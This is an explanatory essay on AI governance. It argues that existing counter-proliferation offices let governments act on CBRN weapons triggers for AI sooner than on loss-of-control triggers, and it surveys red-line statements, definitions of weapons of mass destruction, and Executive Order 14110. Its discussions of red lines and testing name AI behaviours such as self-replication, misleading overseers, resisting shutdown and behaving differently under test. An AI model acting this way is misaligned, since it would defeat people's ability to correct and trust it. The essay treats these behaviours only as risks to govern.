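# How the established CBRN category eased government uptake of AI weapons triggers

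## AI weapons triggers and the claim about their uptake

An AI weapons trigger is a stated level of help with weapons that, once an AI model can provide it, calls for someone to report, restrict or halt the model. Most such triggers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which governments treat as one class of threat. From 2023 onward, governments and AI companies wrote these triggers into orders, codes and company policies, often alongside triggers for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Although the two dangers had similar formal standing, governments that set these triggers devoted most of the early tests, staff and deadlines to weapons. One explanation is that offices, secret expertise and legal tools for CBRN weapons already existed, while no agency was responsible for AI systems that escape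 human control.

### Triggers, uplift and loss of control

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Its generality creates the regulatory problem, because a model that drafts contracts can also answer questions about virology. The danger can therefore arise without anyone setting out to build a weapons tool.

Officials needed a legal description of such models before they could attach duties to them. The best-known early one is in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) quotes the main part of this description. It covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious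 risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks are substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

By late 2023, a US government order named weapons and loss of control in the same sentence, without ranking them. The later gap in practical work therefore cannot be because officials had never heard of loss of control. The order placed fairly light duties on developers. They had to tell the government about planned training, security measures and ownership of the model, and share the results of any adversarial testing, but as Wasil and colleagues point out, they did not have to run any tests.

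A capability trigger consists of a description of something a model can do, a way of finding out whether a given model can do it, and a consequence. A compute threshold, by contrast, is based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. The consequence of a capability trigger can be strong. Under OpenAI's safety policy, if a model passes the critical level for cyberattack capability, the company is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, often cite this clause.

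Weapons triggers nearly always rest on the idea of uplift, the added ability a person or group gains from an AI model over what they could do without it. As a rough formula:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

Uplift is measured against what someone could do without the model, which includes using search engines and textbooks and asking friends trained in chemistry. A model that recites a textbook therefore gives little uplift to people who own the textbook. Because the same model may help a novice a great deal and a specialist hardly at all, a trigger needs to specify whose ability counts. The documents differ on this. Biden's order was about non-experts. Microsoft's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), refers to "significant capability uplift to an actor" seeking a CBRN weapon, and an actor could be anyone. *Mapping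 General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes both state and non-state actors. All three use words such as "substantially" or "significant" instead of a number.

A loss-of-control trigger depends instead on whether the system copies itself, misleads its overseers or resists shutdown. To measure uplift, a tester can, at least in principle, give the model to one group of people, withhold it from another and compare the results. Loss of control has no such comparison group, and the tester has to draw out behaviour from a system that may act differently when it detects a test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reflects this difference by classing CBRN weapons under malicious use, while treating deception during evaluations as a factor that can apply to many risks. The boundaries of loss of control are also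 less settled than those of CBRN. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists CBRN as a single risk but splits loss of control into a sudden and a gradual risk.

Companies have also had some trouble categorizing loss of control. Microsoft's list has three entries: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and "advanced autonomy", which means expert-level work without supervision, including AI research. Advanced autonomy might precede a loss of control but is not quite the same thing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Microsoft 25% for its coverage of known risks and called for the company to either include loss of control or better justify leaving it out.

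### The red lines of 2024 and 2025

A red line is the strictest sort of trigger because its consequence is prohibition. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, produced the most useful early list of red lines at its second session, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 people signed the resulting statement. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and UK government officials.

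IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines. On weapons, no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction (an older and looser term that largely overlaps with CBRN) or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. On cyberattacks, no system should be able to carry out autonomously an attack that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The other three lines are about control:

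- No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The other four lines depend on the line on deception, because a developer who cannot trust the tests of a model does not know whether the model has crossed any of them, including the line on weapons.

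The weapons line also has more institutional support than the neighbouring lines. It draws on two treaties in force, with member states, agreed prohibitions and, for chemical weapons, an inspectorate. The word "unduly" has no comparable support, and in March 2024 no one was responsible for deciding how much influence is too much for a piece of software. This advantage is limited, since "substantially increase" is also vague and the treaties do not settle what it means for a chatbot. Nor did the signatories rank the lines. They asked for the same measures for all five, including registration of models and training runs above set thresholds, and a duty on developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a line. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research group FAR.AI, describes senior Chinese officials as enthusiastic when the scientists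 presented the proposal on the second day. Enthusiasm commits officials to very little, and it does not show whether bioweapons or self-copying software interested them more.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run it. Its signatories include more than 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people, 15 of whom have won a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Unlike the Beijing statement, the call does not commit its signatories to any particular red line. The organisers instead offer ten examples, divided into uses of AI, such as nuclear launch decisions and mass surveillance, and behaviours of AI. They list help with weapons of mass destruction under behaviours,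 along with self-replication and a "termination principle" against developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* organisers report that the same six domains, including CBRN uplift and loss of control, have come up in each of their workshops since the launch. People who attend workshops on red lines are a selected group, so this is better evidence about experts than about states. Still, it fits the Beijing list, and specialists who draw up catalogues of unacceptable AI risks do not seem to put weapons ahead of loss of control. The governance mapping of twenty jurisdictions treats only these two risks as "brightlines" because, in its account, they are inherent to advanced general-purpose capabilities and do not apply to narrow AI.

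The campaign's material does separate chemical weapons from self-replicating software in one respect, because it cites an existing body for the first but no equivalent for the second. The organisers point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty body for chemical arms, as a model for how to draft concrete lines. It already had members, chemists and a reason to address the issue when it began listing, in a March 2026 report, ways in which people might misuse AI for such weapons. For verifying compliance in general, the organisers suggest a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with a role for the existing network of AI safety institutes.

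The diplomatic results so far are thin. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed red lines. Later that month, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country wanted no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a risk framework within a year, which would be well past the campaign's deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Loss of control clearly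 has advocates at this level, but it is harder to find an office that would work on it.

### What counts as a bureaucratic home

An agency is a bureaucratic home for a risk if it has a legal mandate, staff and money, relevant expertise, a usable legal instrument, and a seat in interagency decisions. These criteria are not specific to AI, and aviation safety provides a familiar example. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft of that type.

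| Test | What to ask | The airliner panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Does a law or order make this risk the agency's job? | Federal law charges the FAA with the safety of civil flight |
| Staff and money | Does the agency have people and a budget for it now? | The FAA has more than 40,000 employees and a regular budget |
| Expertise | Can its own people judge the technical evidence? | FAA engineers certify aircraft designs, and its inspectors visit factories |
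| Usable legal instrument | Can it make someone act, and soon? | An emergency airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey before they fly again |
| Seat in interagency decisions | Do other agencies have to include it? | The FAA takes part in the official accident investigation |

The fourth test is the easiest to fudge, because an agency can look like a suitable home for an issue and still be unable to stop anything. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which leads accident investigations in the United States, has a mandate, money, excellent engineers and a recognised place in government. It can compel evidence, but it cannot ground an aircraft. If the FAA did not exist, the NTSB's recommendations would only be advice to airlines.

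Passing the tests also doesn't prove that the job is done well. The FAA had been overseeing the factory that left the bolts out of that panel. An institutional home guarantees only that when something goes wrong, it is already clear whose problem it is. Responsibility for AI emergencies was less clear in 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* asked Washington for a clearer division of responsibilities. It proposed that some agency, such as the AI Safety Institute or the cybersecurity agency CISA, regularly interview staff at AI companies. A similar proposal about aircraft could simply have named the FAA. Aviation has become a model for reformers. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system for AI incidents that mirrors the American ones for aviation and for hazardous life-science research.

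### Why political scientists expect a home to matter

The idea that existing offices shape the response to new problems is much older than AI. Its most famous version is in Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison proposed treating a government as a loose alliance of organisations, although people tend to speak of it as one mind that weighs options and picks the best. In his model, each organisation has its own area of responsibility, standard procedures and a limited stock of rehearsed programmes, and leaders choose from what the organisations can already do. When a new problem arrives, an organisation searches close to what it knows and slightly varies an existing programme, whether or not it fits. The best guide to what a government will do next is therefore what its organisations are already doing, and large changes tend to come only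 after an undeniable failure.

This implies that weapons offices will be early to adapt their existing routines for pathogens, precursors and centrifuges to AI. It also implies that governments will either leave loss of control unaddressed until a serious incident or fit it into the nearest existing programme, probably cybersecurity. The weapons work itself may suit the offices' old scenarios better than the new technology.

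Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the models' internal logic and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The AI case also poses a difficulty for the theory, because the British and American governments both set up new AI safety institutes within about a year of ChatGPT's release. A defender of Allison can reply that new units borrow their staff and scenarios from old ones. That may be true, but a theory consistent with both the absence and the creation of new offices predicts little, and the reply needs evidence about what those institutes did first.

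Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones start from the premise that governments, like people, have limited attention. Small communities of specialists handle most issues most of the time, and can work on thousands in parallel, while Congress and the president can take up only a few at once. When a single interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call the arrangement a policy monopoly. It consists of an institution responsible for the issue and a simple, powerful image that supports the institution's claim to that responsibility. Their example is civilian nuclear power in the United States. Specialists kept control while the public associated nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked the reactors to danger and environmental damage.

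On this account, the outcome depends on who defines the problem. If weapons specialists take up AI first, "AI risk" comes to mean proliferation, and the work goes ahead quietly among people who already know each other. Loss of control has no such community inside government, so it must compete for the attention of presidents and legislatures, where an issue can stall for years and then move very fast. Baumgartner and colleagues observe that American states sometimes act on a problem that has failed to reach the national agenda, and there is some evidence of this with AI. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds loss of control in a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, as well as in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

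*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes securitisation, a process in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values. If the audience accepts this, measures that ordinary politics would not allow become acceptable. The size of the danger does not determine whether the audience is persuaded. Persuasion is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority and if people already regard the thing in question as threatening.

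Warnings about AI weapons should securitise more easily than warnings about loss of control, even though loss of control is the more literally existential claim. The only reason is the audience. Officials and voters accepted long ago that nerve agents and engineered viruses justify secrecy and emergency powers, so they readily accept the same measures when the warning is about AI and bioweapons. They still have to be persuaded that software that resists shutdown justifies them. People often use the word "securitisation" to complain about overreach, and in *Locked Down*, an essay on AI policy, Leicht worries about frontier AI ending up in the hands of the intelligence community. But Leicht also thinks the technology has real security risks, and wants civilian agencies, the legislature and third parties to share the power that comes with managing them.

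The three accounts explain the same result by different causes. Allison's depends on offices and routines. Under securitisation, a country with no weapons offices could still give weapons the same early attention if its people feared them enough. Baumgartner and Jones's account falls somewhere between these two, since their monopolies need both an institution and an image.

### The claim in five premises

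The institutional explanation is really several claims that tend to travel together. Separated, they are:

1. CBRN was a settled category before frontier AI arrived, the product of decades of arms control and counter-terrorism.
2. The category came with working institutions, which is to say agencies that pass the five tests.
3. Governments used those institutions for AI, and did not merely have them.
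4. Loss of control had no equivalent.
5. This difference explains the difference in uptake.

In this claim, "uptake" means practical work: tests that officials ran or commissioned, staff they assigned, deadlines they set, and legal powers they used or prepared to use. If a mention in an official text were enough, the two risks would have nearly equal uptake, as Biden's order shows.

Documents and budgets can more or less settle the first four premises, though the fourth needs some care. By November 2025, when Apollo Research counted where loss of control appeared, legislators in several jurisdictions had written it into texts, some of which carry legal force. A statute that mentions a risk may give an agency its mandate, but it does not by itself supply staff, expertise or a way to halt a model. The fourth premise holds if it means that no agency passed all five tests when governments were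 choosing their first triggers, but not if it means that governments ignored the risk.

The fifth premise is causal and much harder to establish. It rests on only two cases, CBRN weapons, which government offices already handled, and loss of control, which had no such office. The two risks also differ in other ways, including how easily they can be measured. An agency with no background in weapons might still have begun with CBRN because it could compare novices who had a model with novices who did not. It had no similar experiment for a system that may behave differently when it detects a test.

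## How CBRN became one government category

The first premise of the institutional explanation is that CBRN was a settled category before frontier AI arrived. All four types of weapon were on one list by August 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments had to define which weapons it covered. A separate commission was already responsible for atomic weapons and other means of mass destruction, so the Conventional Armaments commission divided the work by listing what it excluded: atomic explosives, weapons made from radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with a comparable destructive effect.

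### From NBC to CBRN

Armies grouped these weapons because soldiers need much the same masks, suits, detectors and decontamination equipment against all of them. During the Cold War, armies usually called them NBC, for nuclear, biological and chemical. The term left out radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and which armies had tested but not adopted.

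Reichart (2001) still used the term "NBC" in *Adversary Use of NBC Weapons*, three months after the September 11 attacks. He was wary of the alternative, "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD), because it reinforced a belief that enemies would save their chemical and biological weapons for a last resort.

The attacks made radiological weapons, which the term NBC left out, a greater concern. A terrorist group was unlikely to build a nuclear weapon, but it might steal a radioactive source from a hospital and pack it around a bomb. The US military's joint manual on fighting in contaminated environments had NBC in its title in 2000 and CBRN in 2008.

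Treaties already banned or restricted most of these weapons, chiefly the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) bound all states, whichever treaties they had joined, to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors making, acquiring, moving or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States also had to account for related materials, protect them physically, police their borders for trafficking and control exports. They had six months to send a first report to a new committee, which was set up for two years at most but now has a mandate until 2032.

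Duties like these are hard to carry out unless someone is responsible for them, so even a country with no weapons programme and little interest in arms control now needed customs officers who could recognise sensitive goods and a ministry that could answer the committee's letters. The results were uneven. The UN Security Council had expected this and invited better-equipped states to help those without the necessary laws or experience. It also encouraged national control lists but did not strictly require them. The resolution's binding paragraphs do not mention radiological weapons, so despite its date it was an NBC resolution rather than a CBRN one.

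### More than forty definitions

Officials who agreed on the category's main members still disagreed about how to define it. According to Enemark's *Farewell to WMD* (2011), Seth Carus of the US National Defense University found more than 40 meanings of "weapons of mass destruction" in a 2006 survey. In a later version of the survey, the university's Occasional Paper 8, Carus sorted them into families. The narrowest covers only NBC weapons, while the widest includes other means of causing massive disruption, such as cyberattacks. Enemark considered whether to abandon the phrase. That would be awkward because three treaties that bind the United States contain it, and Carus argued that their negotiators must have had something definite in mind.

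The US government alone uses several definitions of WMD. The Defense Department's definition, which Franklin (2019) quotes in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, covers only CBRN weapons that can cause mass casualties or a high order of destruction. A law on defence against such weapons, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2302*, similarly requires a weapon to be intended or able to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people". The criminal law sets no minimum scale of harm. Its list of WMD in the U.S. Code (2012) begins with "any destructive device", a term that includes bombs and grenades. The other three entries, which FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2332a* gives in full, are weapons that work through toxic chemicals, biological agents or radiation.

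| Definition | Radiological weapons | Ordinary bombs | Must threaten mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN commission, 1948 | Yes | No | Only for future types of weapon |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Not named | No | No |
| US criminal law | Yes | Yes | No |
| US law on defence against WMD | Yes | No | Yes |
| US Defense Department | Yes | No | Yes |

### Bombs, fentanyl and AI

These definitions can differ widely on conventional explosives. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, federal prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a weapon of mass destruction. He and his brother had killed three people with pressure-cooker bombs, which were not WMD under the Defense Department's definition. The disagreement has done little harm because the two definitions serve different purposes. Prosecutors want a serious charge that covers many kinds of attack, while the military needs to know which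 attacks call for specialist units.

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is a harder case. On 15 December 2025, President Trump designated illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals as weapons of mass destruction. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), gives four reasons: two milligrams can kill, overdoses have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, the trade funds cartel violence, and an organised enemy could use the drug in a large-scale attack. Only the last reason is about a weapon in the ordinary sense. That worry has some basis, because in 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas containing fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died.

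The order required the military to add fentanyl to its directives on chemical incidents, and the Department of Homeland Security to use intelligence on WMD and proliferation to find smuggling networks. The label let officials use a different set of offices against the same drug. Under the institutional explanation, something similar happened with AI.

Drug enforcement may not have needed those offices. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* recounts that the idea stalled during Trump's first term, when the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and other agencies said they already had adequate tools. In DEA's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), however, the agency's administrator described standing in the Oval Office for the signing of the order. An expert interviewed by PolitiFact thought the order would mostly help the administration rally support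 for military action. An executive order also cannot amend the criminal statute, which covers toxic chemicals only in a weapon designed or intended to cause death or serious injury, and most dealers do not intend to kill their customers. Brookings also warns that if governments labeled other potent drugs this way, they could dilute controls on actual CBRN weapons.

AI itself does not fit the category, because the American statutes describe weapons that injure people through chemicals, organisms, radiation or explosion. The 1948 clause on future weapons might cover an AI system as destructive as an atomic bomb, but only if people thought of the system as a weapon. AI fits more easily as a means of getting a weapon. The UN Security Council's definition of "related materials" includes technology that could be used to design or produce these weapons, provided that a treaty, a multilateral arrangement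 or a national control list covers it. A model that guides someone through making a pathogen is close to that definition, even if no list names it. A model that escapes human control falls outside the usual definitions, however dangerous it is, because nobody is using it as a weapon or to acquire one.

The first premise holds reasonably well despite these cases. The category is settled enough for governments to decide whose job something is. Officials have disagreed about whether pressure cookers and opioids belong in it, but hardly anyone has disputed that nerve agents, weaponised anthrax and nuclear warheads do.

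### Four unlike weapons

The four types of weapon are far less alike in how much an AI model could help someone make them. A model that supplies knowledge could help a great deal where knowledge is the main obstacle, but where the obstacle is a rare metal, the user would still have to find it.

Bajema and Zarka spent a year studying this question for *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), with funding from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They surveyed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons experts on each stage of development, from research to delivery, and then held a workshop with people from government, academia and industry. They worked from the idea that today's AI can directly affect only the parts of weapons work that people have turned into data or can automate. They relied on expert judgment because few historical cases exist, and they favoured experts who advise governments.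 The results are therefore a better guide to what the weapons community believes than to what AI can do.

Of the CBRN weapons, nuclear weapons need the materials that are hardest to obtain. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a bomb requires roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Usually only a state can produce either, and the large plants required are difficult to hide. Much of the design knowledge is also secret, so a model trained on public text will lack information that a bomb-maker needs. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to make nuclear programmes more efficient without enabling new groups to start them.

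Radiological weapons take little knowledge to make, and the material for them can be found in hospitals and factories around the world. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and accidentally contaminated about 250 people, four of whom died. A criminal or a small group could plausibly misuse such a source, but a chatbot would not add much to what they could already do.

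The basic chemistry of chemical weapons is decades old, and much of it is public. But governments control the main precursors, and making an agent in quantity without poisoning oneself takes practical skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and its own plant. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, far fewer than it could have killed with a purer agent and a better means of spreading it. AI might help such a group troubleshoot. The experts in Bajema and Zarka's study expected incremental gains.

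Among CBRN weapons, biological weapons depend most on knowledge. Scientists publish much of the relevant research, companies store pathogen genomes as digital files, and a living agent can multiply, so its maker does not need a large stock of scarce material. Plausible misusers include states, terrorist groups and lone insiders such as the US Army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. Laboratory skill and delivery remain serious obstacles, which is largely why Bajema and Zarka concluded in September 2025 that AI was not yet revolutionising WMD. Less than a year later, Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expected models to be close to giving substantial help even to moderately resourced state programmes. Her evidence included a 2025 benchmark on which a model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she notes that it measures knowledge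 and not the ability to make a weapon.

A trigger for "CBRN uplift" combines one danger that AI could greatly increase with others that it may barely affect. In practice, people have treated these dangers separately. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats concentrated on chemical and biological weapons, and some companies separate nuclear from biological risk. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that the narrowing has gone too far, with most of the attention on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little on states and organised groups. They also argue that a test for help with pandemic viruses cannot replace a test for help with sarin, because the technical steps are entirely different.

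### Does the focus on CBRN hide other dangers?

Weapons specialists Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that imagined AI bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare. They say that after 2001, people from adjacent or unrelated fields filled the debate with untested scenarios about terrorists and drowned out those who knew the weapons. They think this is happening again as the government closes or shrinks its expert offices. The government has also stopped funding a University of Maryland database on violent groups' involvement with CBRN weapons, the sort of evidence Arnold and Mauroni would like officials to use.

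Arnold and Mauroni accept that the concerns about AI may be valid, but they object to letting a hypothetical threat replace existing ones before anyone has made a proper threat assessment. The Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been roughly flat for 20 years, so each new scenario spreads the same money over more threats. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how much money or staff time has moved to AI, so it is hard to tell whether AI scenarios have displaced other work or only press coverage of other threats. In their account, the AI scenarios came from outside the weapons offices while those offices were losing people, which also complicates the institutional explanation.

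In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) want attention to move outside CBRN altogether. They argue that the focus on hypothetical weapons has hidden the military uses of AI that already endanger civilians, namely intelligence, surveillance and target selection. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel has used in Gaza. *Mind the Gap* acknowledges that these are not general-purpose models but treats them as a precedent for military use of commercial models, whose training data includes personal information that could help an army find people.

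Khlaaf and colleagues also trace policy errors to the CBRN focus. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting thresholds of 10^26 computing operations for training most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In October 2024 almost no model reached the general threshold, so developers could supply models for targeting without having to report anything. Khlaaf and colleagues would instead remove personal data from the training of commercial models, and perhaps keep those models out of military systems.

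They are right that CBRN triggers don't restrict targeting. But officials might not have restricted it even if they had never heard of AI bioweapons. Governments want to keep chemical and biological weapons out of everyone's hands, but they buy targeting software for themselves. That conflict of interest would exist whatever the first AI triggers had covered.

The best reply to Arnold and Mauroni is that some evidence will arrive too late to be useful. For *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) held five workshops with specialists in AI safety and in CBRN deterrence, and drew up a research agenda for the Pentagon. They want officials to study how AI changes deterrence, crisis management and the balance between attack and defence while the threats are still emerging. Their work also goes beyond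 imagined attacks, since they expect AI to help with detection and crisis response.

In her own article, Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, explains why biology in particular needs advance planning. Cyberattacks are common, so defenders can learn from them and already have channels for sharing what they learn. Biological attacks are rare, much of the intelligence is highly classified, and government and AI companies have no comparable channel. She proposes a centre where cleared staff from both sides would share threat information, beginning with biological risks. Open research also has limits. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by ASIS International, warns that studying how AI could help with weapons could itself breach security laws or the weapons conventions. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, in the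 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that several AI companies have added safeguards without waiting for proof, because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

None of this establishes how much officials should spend on AI scenarios and how much on chloropicrin. A better database of past attempts would help with both, and Arnold and Mauroni's case for one is compatible with everything Hersman proposes. A research agenda on AI and CBRN does less to answer Khlaaf and colleagues, because it is more of what they object to.

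The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the argument for planning ahead to AI in general: waiting for definitive evidence may itself carry risks, so policymakers should ask whether the evidence will come in time to change course. This argument applies to loss of control at least as well as to bioweapons, because loss of control has few precedents and the first serious case might be hard to reverse. If officials planned early for bioweapons but not for loss of control, scarce evidence cannot explain the difference.

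## Counter-proliferation offices and the orders that gave them AI work

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at least six US government offices already worked on counter-proliferation, which means stopping states and groups from acquiring, spreading or using CBRN weapons. The institutional explanation holds only if these offices could take on AI work and the government gave it to them.

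| Office | Part of | Founded | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Defense Department | 1998 | Helps the military and partner countries detect, secure and destroy CBRN weapons |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Energy Department | 2000 | Maintains American warheads, secures nuclear material and responds to nuclear emergencies |
| National Counterproliferation Center | Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | 2004, by statute | Coordinates intelligence on the spread of CBRN weapons |
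| Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation | State Department | 2005 | Runs nonproliferation diplomacy and sanctions |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate | FBI | 2006 | Investigates attempts to get or use these weapons |
| Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Office | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | 2017, with a statute in 2018 | Detects CBRN threats inside the country and trains local responders |

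Four of the six offices were created after the September 11 attacks, when the main fear was that terrorists would get hold of a weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI has a similar emphasis, since its weapons clause is about AI helping non-experts.

Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 3057 (National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center)* traces the intelligence centre to a law of December 2004. Congress added biosecurity to the centre's name in 2022. The Countering WMD Office was the youngest of the six and had the most practical work. Its staff bought radiation detectors, tested the air in large cities for pathogens and trained police and firefighters.

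For weapons, these offices did well on most of the five tests of a bureaucratic home. They had mandates, budgets, specialists and regular seats in interagency meetings. But their legal instruments were uneven. FBI agents can arrest someone who tries to make ricin, and the Energy Department controls secret nuclear information by law, but the Countering WMD Office could not order an AI company to test a model or delay its release.

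### How the White House assigns a task

The White House uses the interagency process to handle the many problems that concern several departments but belong entirely to none. The National Security Council, which Congress set up in 1947, is at the centre of this process on security matters. Its staff circulate a draft, officials from the departments argue over it in working groups, and unresolved disagreements go up to deputies and then to cabinet members. The president eventually signs a document stating, in much the same words for each task, that one official "shall" do something "in consultation with" or "in coordination with" certain others within a set number of days.

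A lead agency told to consult other agencies has to ask for their views. Coordination usually implies that it should also try to get their agreement. Either way, the lead agency writes the product and has to explain a missed deadline.

In a typical example, Biden's order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, in consultation with the Secretary of Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The order did not mention the Countering WMD Office and did not need to, because the Secretary already had that office to pass the task to.

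This formula gives established risks an advantage that has little to do with how dangerous they are. Whoever drafts a task has to name a lead agency. In October 2023, several agencies could have led work on CBRN weapons, and each had staff who could start immediately. No agency was an obvious choice for work on models that evade human control, and the AI Safety Institute did not yet exist.

A president can direct agencies by executive order but needs a statute to impose duties on companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports from AI developers. Congress has to provide the money, and the next president can revoke the order with a signature.

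### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) uses the term "dual-use foundation models" for models that pose dangers such as help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, commented that the definition extends to easily modified models because a few hundred dollars' worth of further training is often enough to remove a model's safeguards. Perhaps for the same reason, a model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

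Biden treated the three dangers differently when he assigned the work. The table below lists the main tasks in section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security. Deadlines run from the date of the order unless otherwise noted.

| Danger | Lead agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Homeland Security | Evaluate how AI could help with CBRN threats and report to the president | 180 days |
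| CBRN, infrastructure and energy | Energy | Plan and develop tools to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats | 270 days |
| Biological | Defense | Commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies | 120 days |
| Biological | OSTP | Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 180 days |
| Biological | Commerce | Begin work with industry on technical standards for this screening | 180 days |
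| Biological | Homeland Security | Develop a way to stress-test the screening, then report every year | 180 days after OSTP's framework |
| CBRN and cyber | Chief Data Officer Council | Write guidelines for checking whether federal data could help attackers | 270 days |
| Biological and cyber | Commerce | Start an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities | 270 days |
| Cyber | Defense and Homeland Security | Try out AI tools that find and fix flaws in government software | 180 days |
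| Cyber | Commerce | Propose rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models | 90 days |
| All three | Commerce | Require developers to report their training plans, security measures and test results | 90 days |

The table has no row for evasion of human control alone. The last row comes closest. Until Commerce had written guidance on testing, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run for self-replication, as well as for help with biological weapons and for finding software flaws. Commerce also had 270 days to write general guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The order defined red-teaming broadly enough to include undesirable behaviour by the system itself. But Biden did not ask any official to investigate whether models could evade human control and report back to him, as he had asked the Secretary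 of Homeland Security to do for CBRN.

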